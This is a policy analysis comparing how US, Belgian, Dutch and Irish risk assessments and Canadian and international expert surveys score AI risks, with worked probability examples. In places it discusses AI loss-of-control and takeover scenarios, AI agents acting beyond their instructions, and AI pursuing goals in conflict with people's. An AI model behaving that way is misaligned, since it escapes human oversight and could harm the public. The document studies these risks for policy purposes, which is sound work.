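Willis and colleagues placed the hazards on a grid, with the quality of the evidence on one axis instead of likelihood. The other axis shows the geographic extent of the consequences, from regional to global. AI appears twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once for "unaligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad human-level abilities whose goals conflict with people's. The researchers chose the positions by qualitative judgement rather than calculating them from scores.

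The grid is meant to help governments choose a type of response. If a hazard is regional and well understood, such as a small asteroid, emergency agencies can use existing planning systems. For global or poorly understood hazards, the researchers recommended new institutions and strategies that would work reasonably well in many futures. They also suggested designing the strategies so that governments can adjust them as new information arrives.

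The report advises governments to develop plans and strategies when "adequate evidence" supports the assessment of a risk, which could put AI at a disadvantage. An official who followed this rule strictly would plan for asteroids, because scientists understand them, but would fund research on AI before planning for it. The order would depend on how well people understood each danger, not on how likely or harmful it was. Another recommendation softens this by calling for planning methods that can handle uncertainty that research cannot remove. The report does not explain how an agency should divide a limited budget between the two recommendations.

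### AI as an amplifier of other hazards

Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical effect of its own. Willis and colleagues compared it to "pouring gas on a fire" because it mainly makes other dangers worse. People could deliberately use it to cause a catastrophe, or it could influence important systems in ways that conflict with human goals.

Nuclear war is their most detailed example. They thought an AI system was unlikely to launch a weapon by itself. They considered it more likely that a leader would order an attack because a faulty decision-support system falsely indicated that enemy missiles were on the way. Leaders could also start a war because they trusted AI too much, for instance if they believed it could find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike.

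AI could also reduce some of the same hazards by helping scientists develop vaccines, find asteroids or cut carbon emissions. The researchers did not try to calculate AI's net effect on any hazard.

Likelihood and impact would have been hard to state in either assessment, even with better evidence about AI. If AI doubled the chance of nuclear war, the increase would be tiny on the lowest published estimates, enormous on the middle ones, and impossible on the highest, which exceed 80%. The effect of AI as an amplifier depends on the size of the risk it amplifies, and nobody has a credible figure for the risk of nuclear war. The UK's cyber scores have a milder version of this problem because they include AI's contribution without showing how large it is.

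The researchers did make one comparison of likelihood. They judged that AI was about as likely to be used in ways that cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans were to cause one, and added that this "seems high as it is". So they were willing to make a rough judgement when they could compare AI with something familiar. This judgement is somewhat at odds with their statement that evidence was too weak to suggest AI's added effects would lead to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

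### Loss of control and the missing response plan

Willis and colleagues were more dismissive of loss of control. They called the likelihood of AI taking over and disempowering humanity "unknowable" over a period such as 100 years, but found "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur in the next 30 years". They described the hypotheses behind the scenario as thought exercises in philosophical circles.

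Many readers will take this to mean that the probability is low. Earlier in the report, the researchers warned against that kind of inference, writing that low confidence "is not a proxy for low probability". Their sources for the 30-year claim are also weak. One is an article about AI consciousness, and the other is a paper on whether sudden jumps in the abilities of AI models are a mirage. An AI system would not have to be conscious to escape human control, and its abilities could become dangerous through steady improvement as well as a sudden jump.

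The description of loss of control as a philosophical exercise has also become outdated. Two years later, the British government was preparing for serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions. Such incidents would be far smaller than the disempowerment of humanity, so they do not show that the larger scenario is likely, but assessors can study them in addition to thought experiments.

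For each hazard, the researchers listed ways to prevent it, limit the damage and recover. For AI, they wrote "not applicable" under response and recovery because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. That entry goes too far, since they recommended elsewhere that governments invest in civil defence and society's resilience because these would help with many catastrophes, possibly all. The 2022 Act also calls for a strategy to meet people's basic needs if several levels of critical infrastructure are destroyed or go offline for a long time. Emergency managers could prepare for that without knowing whether an AI system, a hostile state or a solar storm would cause it.

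### The 17 sector assessments

The other federal exercise dealt with smaller, more immediate dangers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required agencies to assess within 90 days, and then every year, how the use of AI could endanger critical infrastructure. Nine agencies share responsibility for 16 sectors, including energy, dams, hospitals and banking. By January 2024 they had submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for a subsector.

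The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, gave them a template and three categories of risk. The first was the use of AI to plan or carry out attacks, the second was attacks on AI systems that a power station or hospital relied on, and the third was AI failure caused by poor design or installation. The third category includes unintended behaviour, so a limited form of loss of control would fit there.

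The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the results in December 2024. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-25-107435), checked all 17 documents against six criteria drawn from federal guidance on risk assessment.

| Criterion | Fully met | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | None |
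| Identify potential risks, including likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | All 17 fell short |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to particular risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Most of the assessments described threats, weaknesses and possible impacts, but only one identified likelihood. None measured both the magnitude of harm and its probability, which GAO considered necessary for evaluating the level of risk. According to DHS, the agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI.

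The missing likelihoods also affected the last row of the table. The agencies proposed sensible measures, such as backup systems, testing, and a kill switch for a compromised AI system. But most agencies did not specify which risk each measure would reduce, partly, in the auditors' view, because they had not evaluated the level of risk. An electricity company could learn that a kill switch was a good idea, but not whether to install one before or after improving its tests.

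### What the agencies were supposed to estimate

Even if every agency had supplied a likelihood, the figures might not have been comparable. GAO defined the likelihood of occurrence as the probability that a given threat is "capable of exploiting a given vulnerability". Its definition of the level of risk refers instead to the probability that an event will occur. For a deliberate attack, these can be very different quantities:

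P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will attack the AI system controlling a water plant this year, and a 60% chance that an attack would succeed. The chance of a successful attack this year is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. One agency might write 60% and another 3%, each following part of the guidance. The UK method avoids some of this confusion because its likelihood scores always refer to a whole scenario rather than one step of it.

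### The agencies' reasons

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short. Most also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they had little data on them. CISA officials said that the shortage of historical data might continue, in which case more time would not have solved the problem.

Another, simpler explanation is that most agencies had followed the DHS guidance and template from late 2023, which did not ask them to estimate likelihood, evaluate the level of risk or match measures to risks. The auditors called this a key contributing factor. The blanks therefore don't show that the agencies had tried to estimate likelihood and found it impossible. Some may have had a reasonable idea of the likelihood but no place in the template to record it.

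RAND's argument against probabilities is less convincing for these smaller risks. A global AI catastrophe has never happened, but software that forecasts electricity demand makes errors every week. An energy company can count the errors, see how often staff catch them, and estimate the chance that one causes a blackout within a year. The likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate, though the UK's risk owners estimate it for every cyber scenario. The agencies could have given rough likelihood bands for many of the uses they identified, and explained why they could not for the others.

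### What happened to the recommendation

GAO's one recommendation was that DHS quickly update its guidance and template to fill the gaps and share the new versions with all nine agencies. DHS agreed. It had already issued a better template in August 2024, with instructions for agencies to match measures to uses of AI and to include percentages or rankings, but GAO found that this template still did not fully cover likelihood. A framework that DHS published that November covered impact but not likelihood.

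DHS promised further guidance by 31 March 2025, two months after the agencies' second round of assessments was due. On 20 January 2025, days before the assessments were due, President Trump revoked the executive order that required them.

The recommendation was still open in February 2026, when GAO last reported on its progress. DHS had paused work under a 2024 presidential memorandum on infrastructure security while the government reviewed its preparedness policies. Officials did not expect final guidance from the review until June 2026, and agencies would then need more time to carry it out. DHS now estimates it will meet the recommendation by 31 March 2027, two years later than it first planned. The update does not mention a second round of sector assessments.

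GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, later covered part of the same subject in a different format. It describes recent attacks and lists 16 policy options. In February 2026, for example, an attacker with little skill reportedly used stolen passwords and several commercial AI services to break into devices. In June, investigators found that attackers had used AI agents to test malicious code against security products. The policy options include requiring human approval before an AI security tool takes a consequential action, and keeping a simpler backup in case the tool fails.

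These cases are the kind of evidence that agencies lacked in January 2024. They could help an assessor judge what attackers can do, though a list of known attacks does not show how often attackers try or fail. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI. The November report does not replace the sector assessments, because it covers cybersecurity as a whole and does not compare the risks to water, energy and other services.

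Outside government, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 briefing for policymakers, also gives no scores. It divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and recommends that the government track a few early-warning indicators, such as how long AI systems can work autonomously and how much people use AI in research and development. Each indicator would be tied to a decision. It also suggests asking anyone who proposes a policy what evidence would change their mind, and whether that evidence will arrive in time to act. Neither the RAND report nor the sector assessments include such a test.

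### Setting priorities without a likelihood

The RAND report explains why it gives no figure for AI, so officials can see that the evidence is missing, dispute the reasons, and revisit the question when better evidence appears. The report also warns against treating the missing figure as zero, although its chapter on AI partly undermines that warning. Officials cannot use the report to decide whether the next million dollars should go to AI or to pandemics.

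The sector assessments are easier to misunderstand. An agency might omit a risk's likelihood because it considers the risk negligible, because it has no idea how likely the risk is, or because the form had no space for it. The first reason calls for no action, the second for funding research, and the third for fixing the form. Congress learned which reason applied only because auditors interviewed the agencies. The public still cannot tell which sector supplied the one likelihood, because GAO withheld the names of sectors to protect sensitive information. DHS, which had to look for risks common to all the sectors, had no consistent basis for deciding which sector needed help first.

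The sector assessments were closer to being useful in one respect, though. Many spending decisions require only a judgement about whether the likelihood is above a certain level. If a measure costs *C* and would prevent a fraction *e* of a loss *L*, it pays for itself when the chance of the event is greater than *C* / (*e* × *L*). Suppose a backup control system for a water company costs $2 million over five years and would halve the damage from a $1 billion AI failure. It is worth buying if the five-year chance of the failure is above 0.4%, so two engineers who put that chance at 1% and 20% could agree to buy it.

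Most of the sector assessments already described impacts and possible measures, so agencies could have added costs and calculated such thresholds. This would be much harder with the RAND report. The calculation requires a figure for the loss, though not for the likelihood, but the report describes the consequences of AI in words and leaves open what a highly capable AI would have to do to cause a global catastrophe.

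The reasons for omitting a number also need regular review, because they may stop being true. The next report under the 2022 Act is not due until December 2033. The sector assessments were supposed to be annual, which would have suited AI much better, but the order requiring them lasted less than 15 months.

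## How Belgium, the Netherlands and Ireland placed AI

Belgium, the Netherlands and Ireland all score emergencies for likelihood and impact, but they discuss AI mainly in work without scores. The Belgian government says it lacks the data to score emerging risks such as AI. Dutch analysts organise their assessment around threats to the country and treat AI as a tool that makes some of those threats worse. Ireland has two documents called the National Risk Assessment, and the one without a matrix lists AI as a separate risk.

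### Belgium's catalogue of 118 risks

The Belgian National Crisis Centre, which coordinates the country's emergency planning, published its risk assessment for 2023–2026 in September 2024. More than 160 experts from almost 140 organisations took part. The catalogue lists 118 risks, and the public report covers 29 of them, which the centre picked because they scored high or because recent incidents had put them in the news. Experts rated the likelihood of the risks and their impact on people, society, the environment and finances.

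The ratings apply to a "most relevant" scenario, which can be much milder than a British reasonable worst case. The scenario for digital infrastructure is a nationwide outage at one telecoms provider that lasts less than an hour. Experts thought this fairly likely, since similar outages had already happened. For electricity, the scenario is a nationwide blackout of at least a day, which they rated very unlikely.

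Most entries in the catalogue are events, such as a dam failure or an attack on a government building. Five are malicious actors: hybrid actors (in practice, states that combine methods such as cyber attacks and disinformation), left-wing extremists, right-wing extremists, religious extremists and organised crime. Attacks have their own entries, so analysts can link one actor to several attacks.

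AI is in a third group, the emerging risks. The catalogue lists twelve, including 5G, quantum computing and climate change. The centre says these do not yet pose a real danger to society but could affect every other risk, for better or worse. It argues that nobody knows how they will develop, so experts cannot assess them the way they assess other risks. The centre would prefer to quantify their effects but lacks the historical data and knowledge, so it describes them in words.

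The shortage of data is a good reason for caution about AI. The claim that emerging risks are not yet a real danger is much weaker, because they also include antimicrobial resistance, which already kills thousands of people a year in Britain. AI-enabled fraud and disinformation had also begun well before 2024.

### How Belgium linked climate change to other risks

Climate change was the only emerging risk whose effects the Belgian experts quantified, because scientists had studied it for decades. They agreed on a single climate scenario and looked ahead to 2050–2053. For each climate-sensitive risk, they kept the risk's scenario and impact fixed and estimated only the change in its direct likelihood, which is the chance that it happens without another risk in the catalogue causing it.

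The effects then spread through the catalogue, because the experts had also recorded which risks cause others. They expected dike failures to become much more likely by 2050, for instance, and dike failures cause coastal floods. If a flood has a direct chance *d*, a dike failure has a chance *t*, and a fraction *q* of dike failures cause a flood, the total chance of a flood is:

P = 1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *tq*)

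Suppose *d* is 1%, *t* is 2% and *q* is one half. The chance of a flood is then about 2.0%. If climate change doubles *t*, the chance of a dike failure, to 4%, the chance of a flood rises to about 3.0%, even though *d*, the direct chance of a flood, is still 1%.

The same structure could account for the effects of AI. The centre names cyber attacks as one of the two most likely causes of a gas shortage, so if AI made such attacks more common, a gas shortage would also become more likely. Someone would still have to estimate how much more common AI would make the attacks, and there is no agreed AI scenario on which to base that estimate. Experts could have worked through two or three scenarios, though the results would have been rougher than those for climate change.

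Keeping the impact fixed would also hide changes in severity. The experts expected the likelihood of heatwaves to rise only slightly by 2050, probably in part because it was already very high, but the method cannot show that heatwaves might become more severe. It would similarly miss the added harm if attackers used AI to make common cyber attacks more damaging.

The Belgian catalogue has no obvious entry for loss of control, in which an AI agent causes damage without anyone directing it, because all five malicious actors are people or organisations and AI appears only as an influence on other risks. The Belgian National Crisis Centre plans a new assessment after 2026 and could add an entry then. The government has already shortened the assessment period once, from the five years covered by the previous edition, the *Belgian National Risk Assessment* for 2018–2023.

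### Dutch scenarios and likelihood classes

The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts, made up of five research organisations and the country's two intelligence services, produces the Dutch government-wide risk analysis (*Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse*). The network's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* contains more than 60 scenarios under nine themes. Experts scored the scenarios in January and February 2022 and judged how likely each was to occur within five years.

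| Likelihood class | Chance within five years | Description in words |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Under 0.05% | No concrete indications, not plausible |
| Unlikely | 0.05–0.5% | No concrete indications, somewhat plausible |
| Somewhat likely | 0.5–5% | No concrete indications, but plausible |
| Likely | 5–50% | Highly plausible, some indications |
| Very likely | 50–100% | Concrete indications that it could happen |

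Experts could use either the percentages or the descriptions, depending on the type of event. The descriptions let them score a threat that has no statistics, which should help with AI. But a scenario without concrete indications can only go in the bottom three classes, so its likelihood cannot exceed 5%, even if the experts think the true chance is higher and the evidence hasn't appeared yet. RAND's researchers later warned against treating a lack of evidence as a sign of low probability.

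Each boundary on the Dutch likelihood scale is ten times the one below it, compared with five times in Britain. If one forecaster put the probability of a disaster at 0.1% and another at 30%, they would be at opposite ends of the British scale but only two classes apart on the Dutch one, which would make the same disagreement look smaller.

The Dutch impact scale is better suited to extreme events. Its top class for deaths starts at 10,000, ten times as high as Britain's, and its top class for costs starts at €50 billion. Deaths and costs are two of 18 criteria, which the network groups under six national security interests, such as physical safety and social and political stability. The scenario of an attack on a cloud provider gets the maximum score for one criterion, damage to the integrity of digital infrastructure, and almost nothing for the others. It still ranks among the nine scenarios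 with the highest combination of likelihood and impact. The analysts cite it to show how hard it is to predict which services a cyber attack would disrupt.

### Uncertainty and technology in the Dutch assessment

Each Dutch scenario occupies one cell of the matrix, without the uncertainty lines that Britain prints on individual risk pages. The network shows uncertainty mainly by scoring several versions of a threat. For respiratory disease, it separately scores a flu epidemic, a flu pandemic and a pandemic resembling Covid-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later recommended a similar approach. Readers can see that the danger could take very different forms, but not how unsure the experts were about any one of them.

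Two other kinds of threat have no scores. Latent threats build up slowly and could become serious in 10 to 20 years, often after a tipping point that people recognise only in hindsight. Wild cards are conceivable but less plausible scenarios whose effects are very uncertain and probably large. A gradual loss of control over AI would fit the description of a latent threat quite well, and a sudden loss of control would fit that of a wild card.

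AI is not one of the 32 threat categories. The network chose its threats from existing analyses, expert advice and recent disasters, and its account of the method does not mention AI. AI does appear in a scored scenario, in which Russia uses deepfakes and other tools to inflame Dutch arguments about refugees and Covid-19. The scenario is also among the nine highest, but its score measures the whole Russian operation, so AI's share is as hard to isolate as it is in the British cyber scores.

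The experts met about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the network was strict about not changing scores in response to later events. When Russia invaded Ukraine just after the scoring sessions, the analysts acknowledged that several scenarios had become more likely but kept the scores, because changing them would have required new expert meetings. The 2022 analysis is still in use, and the Dutch government describes it as part of the government-wide framework in its international security strategy for 2026–2030.

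Newer work covers technology outside the matrix. The National Network of Safety and Security Analysts' *National Security Trend Analysis 2024* (2025) names technological development as one of four transitions changing the security environment, with states in a technology race and non-state groups gaining influence. A month earlier, the intelligence services AIVD and MIVD and the national coordinator for counterterrorism, NCTV, had published a separate analysis of AI, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence", 2024). It uses the same six security interests as the 2022 assessment.

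Its main conclusion is that AI "very likely" strengthens existing threats. On the 2022 matrix, "very likely" means at least a 50% chance that a scenario occurs within five years. In this conclusion, the phrase expresses the services' confidence that AI has an effect, without indicating how large the effect is, so the two uses are not comparable.

Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues (2025) work at Clingendael, an international relations institute that belongs to the analysts' network. In *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI*, they argue that nobody knows how mature AI is or how much room it has to improve, which makes prediction impossible and scenario planning "very difficult". This is a serious problem for the Dutch method, which is built on scenarios, and it might make AI hard to assess that way at all. The British government had nevertheless managed to write five scenarios for AI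 in 2030. Several scenarios with different rates of progress would suit the Dutch method, which already scores several versions of one threat.

### Ireland's two assessments

The office of the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, publishes an overview of strategic risks. The Department of Defence supports a separate emergency planning assessment, which includes a matrix. The OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*, a study of how Ireland handles new dangers, compares the two.

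The Irish government introduced its strategic overview of risks after the financial crisis of 2008, partly to guard against groupthink, and published nine editions in ten years. Officials draft a list of risks and put it out for public consultation, but they don't rank the risks, recommend action or assign owners. Ní Aodha reports in *AI could displace jobs and undermine social cohesion, report warns* that the government points out that the overview highlighted Brexit in 2014, two years before the referendum. A list without scores can evidently give early warning, although nobody has to act on it.

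The Irish government's *National Risk Assessment 2024* lists "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies" as one of 24 strategic risks, separately from cybersecurity. The 2023 edition warned that AI could reshape jobs and help people spread conspiracy theories that cause political instability. The time frame is loose, since the government described the 2023 list as covering the short, medium and long term.

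The emergency planning assessment runs on a three-year cycle. In April 2024 the defence minister told Dáil Éireann (2024), the lower house of parliament, that the assessment contained 22 key risks. The four he named as highest for both probability and impact were antimicrobial-resistant infection, a pandemic, a cyber attack and disruption to critical supply chains. Experts write a reasonable worst-case scenario for each key risk, place it on the matrix and give it a confidence level that reflects the quality and quantity of the data.

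According to RTÉ, the national broadcaster, a working group removes risks that combine high impact with low probability before expert groups estimate likelihood. This order hardly matters for floods, because officials already have a fair idea of how likely they are. To remove loss of control of AI, however, the working group would have to decide that its probability was low before the experts had examined it. The 2020 edition added low-probability, high-impact risks as an area to consider, at the EU's suggestion, so such a risk may still be considered.

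Emerging risks also go without a score. The Irish assessment defines them as "not yet ready for full risk assessment" but likely to appear in the medium to long term. The OECD makes three criticisms, all of which apply to AI. It says this definition confuses new dangers with distant ones, since some new dangers could emerge within days. It also notes that expert groups organised by specialism can miss risks that cut across several fields, and it found no evidence that Ireland used methods designed for deep uncertainty.

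The two Irish documents divide risks much as Britain separates acute from chronic ones, and AI is again named in the strategic half. But Britain classifies a danger by whether it is an event or a continuous pressure, while classification in the Irish emergency process depends on whether officials know enough to assess the danger, so it can be reclassified as evidence improves. At each meeting of the emergency planning task force, departments must report whether an emerging risk should be dropped, watched for longer or moved into formal assessment. Britain has no published equivalent for its chronic risks.

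The route depends on departments noticing changes, and officials told the OECD that they could not tell how well departments were doing this. Ireland also had not rehearsed any emerging risks. One official asked, "How do you exercise an emerging risk?" A research project at Dublin City University had already recommended tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a scenario as if it had happened. Officials could talk through an AI incident in this way without agreeing on its probability.

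### The three assessments compared

Antimicrobial resistance, a slow pressure that every country shares, is a useful comparison for AI. Britain moved it off the matrix and into its chronic risks, the Dutch call it a latent threat, and Belgium lists it with AI among the emerging risks. In Ireland, a resistant infection is one of the four highest risks on the matrix. The bacteria are much the same in Ireland and Belgium, so the difference comes from how officials define the risk. A resistant infection is more specific than resistance in general, and assessors could likewise score a specific AI incident, such as an AI agent disabling a hospital network.

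| Assessment | Is AI scored? | Period | Display of uncertainty | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2023–2026 | No, described in words | Three years; 2050–2053 for climate change | Emerging risks described without ratings | Own entry, as a driver of other risks |
| Netherlands, 2022 | Only as a tool within a wider scenario | Five years; 10–20 years for latent threats | Several scenarios for one threat, each in one cell | Driver of other threats |
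| Ireland, strategic overview, 2024 | No, and no other risk is | Short, medium and long term | Discussion in words | Separate risk |
| Ireland, emergency assessment, 2023 | Emerging risks get no score | Three-year cycle | Confidence level for each key risk | Not among the four highest risks |

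## Canadian and international expert surveys that gave AI numbers

Most of the national assessments gave AI no likelihood of its own. Two surveys got numbers by asking hundreds of people and averaging their answers. A foresight centre in the Canadian government ran one, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland led the other. Neither produced a national risk register, but the results suggest where assessors might place AI on a likelihood-impact matrix if they relied on expert opinion. RAND's researchers had expected expert opinion to be inadequate for a hazard this new.

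### Canada's 35 disruptions

*Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) assesses 35 events and circumstances that could change Canadian society. Policy Horizons Canada, which helps federal departments think about the future, drew the list from published research, expert interviews, conversations with policy makers and workshops with foresight practitioners. Its staff described each disruption in the present tense, as if it had already happened.

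About 500 colleagues, stakeholders and foresight experts from inside and outside the government then answered a survey. Most were probably not AI specialists, since the subjects ranged from antibiotics to housing. They rated each disruption's likelihood and impact from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and estimated how many years away it could be, from one to more than ten. They also identified which related disruptions would become more likely if each one occurred. Policy Horizons Canada plotted the averages and ranked the results.

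| Disruption | Combined rank | Likelihood rank | Impact rank | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 | 10 | Outside the top 10 | 6 |

AI ranked sixth overall because many of the disruptions above it on one scale ranked lower on the other. World war, for example, ranked first for impact but was not among the ten most likely disruptions and missed the combined top ten. The AI entry also overlaps with the other two in the table. Policy Horizons Canada mentions AI-generated content in its description of the first and lists attacks on infrastructure among the possible effects of AI running wild. As with the British cyber scores, nobody can tell how much AI contributed to the ranks of the other two entries.

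"Artificial intelligence runs wild" is a fairly mild scenario despite its title. AI develops rapidly and spreads everywhere, society cannot keep up, and few people understand where and how it is being used. Some respondents may have thought this was already happening in 2024, which would have given them good reason to answer 5 for likelihood. Others may have pictured something closer to loss of control because of the title, and they might have answered 2.

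The numbers on the scale are also hard to interpret because Policy Horizons Canada, unlike the Cabinet Office, attached no percentages to its five points. It warned that the disruptions are plausible futures, not forecasts. The ranks can help officials decide what to discuss first, but not calculate whether a defence is worth its cost.

### What the time axis adds

The third measure is the survey's main advantage over a two-axis matrix. Suppose assessors are almost certain that a danger will arrive in six years and not sooner. It would get the lowest likelihood score on a matrix with a five-year assessment period, but a respondent to the Canadian survey could call it very likely and say that it was six years away.

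The estimate also helps planners decide what to start first. A government can finish a defence that takes five years to build before a danger it expects in six years, but not before one it expects in three. A British matrix would not show this difference between two risks in the same cell.

Policy Horizons Canada published only an average time for each disruption. An average of six years could mean that everyone said six, or that half the respondents said two and half said ten. For AI's capability trajectory, the extent of disagreement may matter more than the average. None of the 35 averages fell within the first two years or reached ten, partly because almost everyone would have to choose the same end of the scale to produce an average there. The estimates also cover only when a disruption could begin, not how quickly it would then develop.

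Analysts at Policy Horizons Canada picked out eight "underanticipated" disruptions, including world war and the failure of antibiotics, that they thought deserved more attention than their survey scores alone would justify. They reasoned that people sometimes think a severe disruption is improbable because it is hard to imagine. They did not include AI among the eight.

The Canadian government's catalogue describes *Disruptions on the horizon* as an annual publication, but in June 2026 it still listed only the 2024 issue, so no later edition has revised the AI items. The six-year estimate predates OpenAI's first reasoning models, after which AI capabilities began to improve faster.

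### How the Delphi study worked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked for probabilities instead of ratings. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 completed all three.

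Participants needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of those who named an employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at leading AI companies. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they said they knew the subject, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

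The 24 risk domains came from an earlier review that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. For each domain, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. They did this first for "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and again for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

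| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million casualties | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
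| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. The next table shows the five domains with the highest average severity.

| Domain | Experts | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for the average | With pragmatic mitigations |
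|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The domain closest to loss of control is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from it at about 17%, or 9% with mitigations. Within each set of figures, the assumption about the response is the same for every risk, which is not true of the British disease scenarios.

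It would be a mistake to treat the 18 probabilities as independent and infer at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because the outcomes are probably correlated and they did not ask for a joint probability. The domains also overlap. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the same attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

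### A million deaths or $100 billion

An outcome was catastrophic if it met any one of the thresholds. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that applied. A financial loss of $100 billion therefore counted the same as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. Governments usually value a life far more highly when they assess safety measures.

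The financial threshold is also much easier to reach. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be $100 billion, even if society as a whole benefited from AI. Another argued that AI-enabled scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, which would add up to $100 billion over the five years. A British assessor would probably classify both as chronic risks.

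News coverage made the results sound more like forecasts of sudden disasters. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) said the study defined a catastrophic outcome as "an event", but the definition also covers losses that build up over several years. A reader who pictures a single event with a million deaths will think the 10% figure refers to something much worse than some of the experts had in mind.

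Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different ways of reaching the same level, and that the thresholds might not be equally bad. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They needed a scale that covered very different harms, and used the best one they could find. The published averages do not show how much of each probability comes from deaths, financial losses or damage to institutions. Separate scores for each kind of harm, as in the UK method, would make this clearer.

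### How far apart the experts were

The 95% intervals in the table show how precisely the researchers measured each average, but are much narrower than the range of individual answers. Multiplying an interval's width by the square root of the number of experts and dividing by 3.92 gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation of those answers. For dangerous capabilities, it is about 27 percentage points, larger than the average of 21.5%.

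Since nobody could answer less than zero, the spread suggests that many answers were well below the average and some were far above it. For example, the average and spread would be about the same if 70% of the experts had answered 4% and the other 30% had answered 62%. On the British scale, the average would then get a likelihood score of 4, even though the first group's answer would score 3 and the second group's would score 5.

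The experts also differed widely in their written comments. One put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, while the panel's average was between 14% and 17%. On discrimination, one expert gave no probability to a catastrophe, but another thought it would be extremely difficult to keep losses below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. Losses at that rate would reach the catastrophic level over five years.

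Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They disagreed more about risks without past cases, such as dangerous capabilities and AI that pursues its own goals, than about risks such as cybercrime. Their priorities also differed. When all 272 experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, only 26.8% included the most common choice, weapons and cyber attacks.

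### Reducing one answer to a cell

The expert who gave no probability to a catastrophe from discrimination expected biased AI systems to spread through hiring, credit, insurance, healthcare and criminal justice without adequate safeguards. The expert's 30% for severe harm covered large and irreversible effects, such as excluding whole demographic groups from housing or healthcare. The second row below is an invented answer for comparison.

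| Answer | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert | 0% | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Invented alternative | 0% | 0% | 85% | 0% | 15% |

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, reduces each distribution to two numbers. The first is the average severity, with the levels numbered from 1 to 5, which for the expert's answer is 0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 4, or 3.3. The second is the probability of substantial harm or worse, which for the same answer is 100%. On a five-by-five grid with British likelihood bands, the answer would go in the cell for impact 3 and likelihood 5.

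The invented answer goes in the same place, because 0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 5 is also 3.3 and the probability of substantial harm or worse is again 100%. But the invented respondent thinks there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, while the other has ruled one out. A government might reasonably pay for very different precautions depending on which respondent it believed.

The cell also doesn't show the effect of mitigations. With mitigations, the expert lowered the probability of substantial harm to 60% and of severe harm to 20%. If the remaining 20% went to the two lowest levels, the average severity would be between 2.8 and 3.0, and the probability of substantial harm or worse would be 80%. The answer would stay in the same cell even though the probability of severe harm had fallen by a third.

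A British risk owner would instead choose a scenario before scoring it. If the owner chose severe harm, the expert's 30% would give a likelihood score of 5. For the invented answer, the owner could choose the catastrophe, whose 15% probability would give a likelihood score of 4. This method distinguishes the two answers, but it discards the larger probability of substantial harm. The result also depends on whether the owner considers a 15% outcome plausible enough to be the reasonable worst case.

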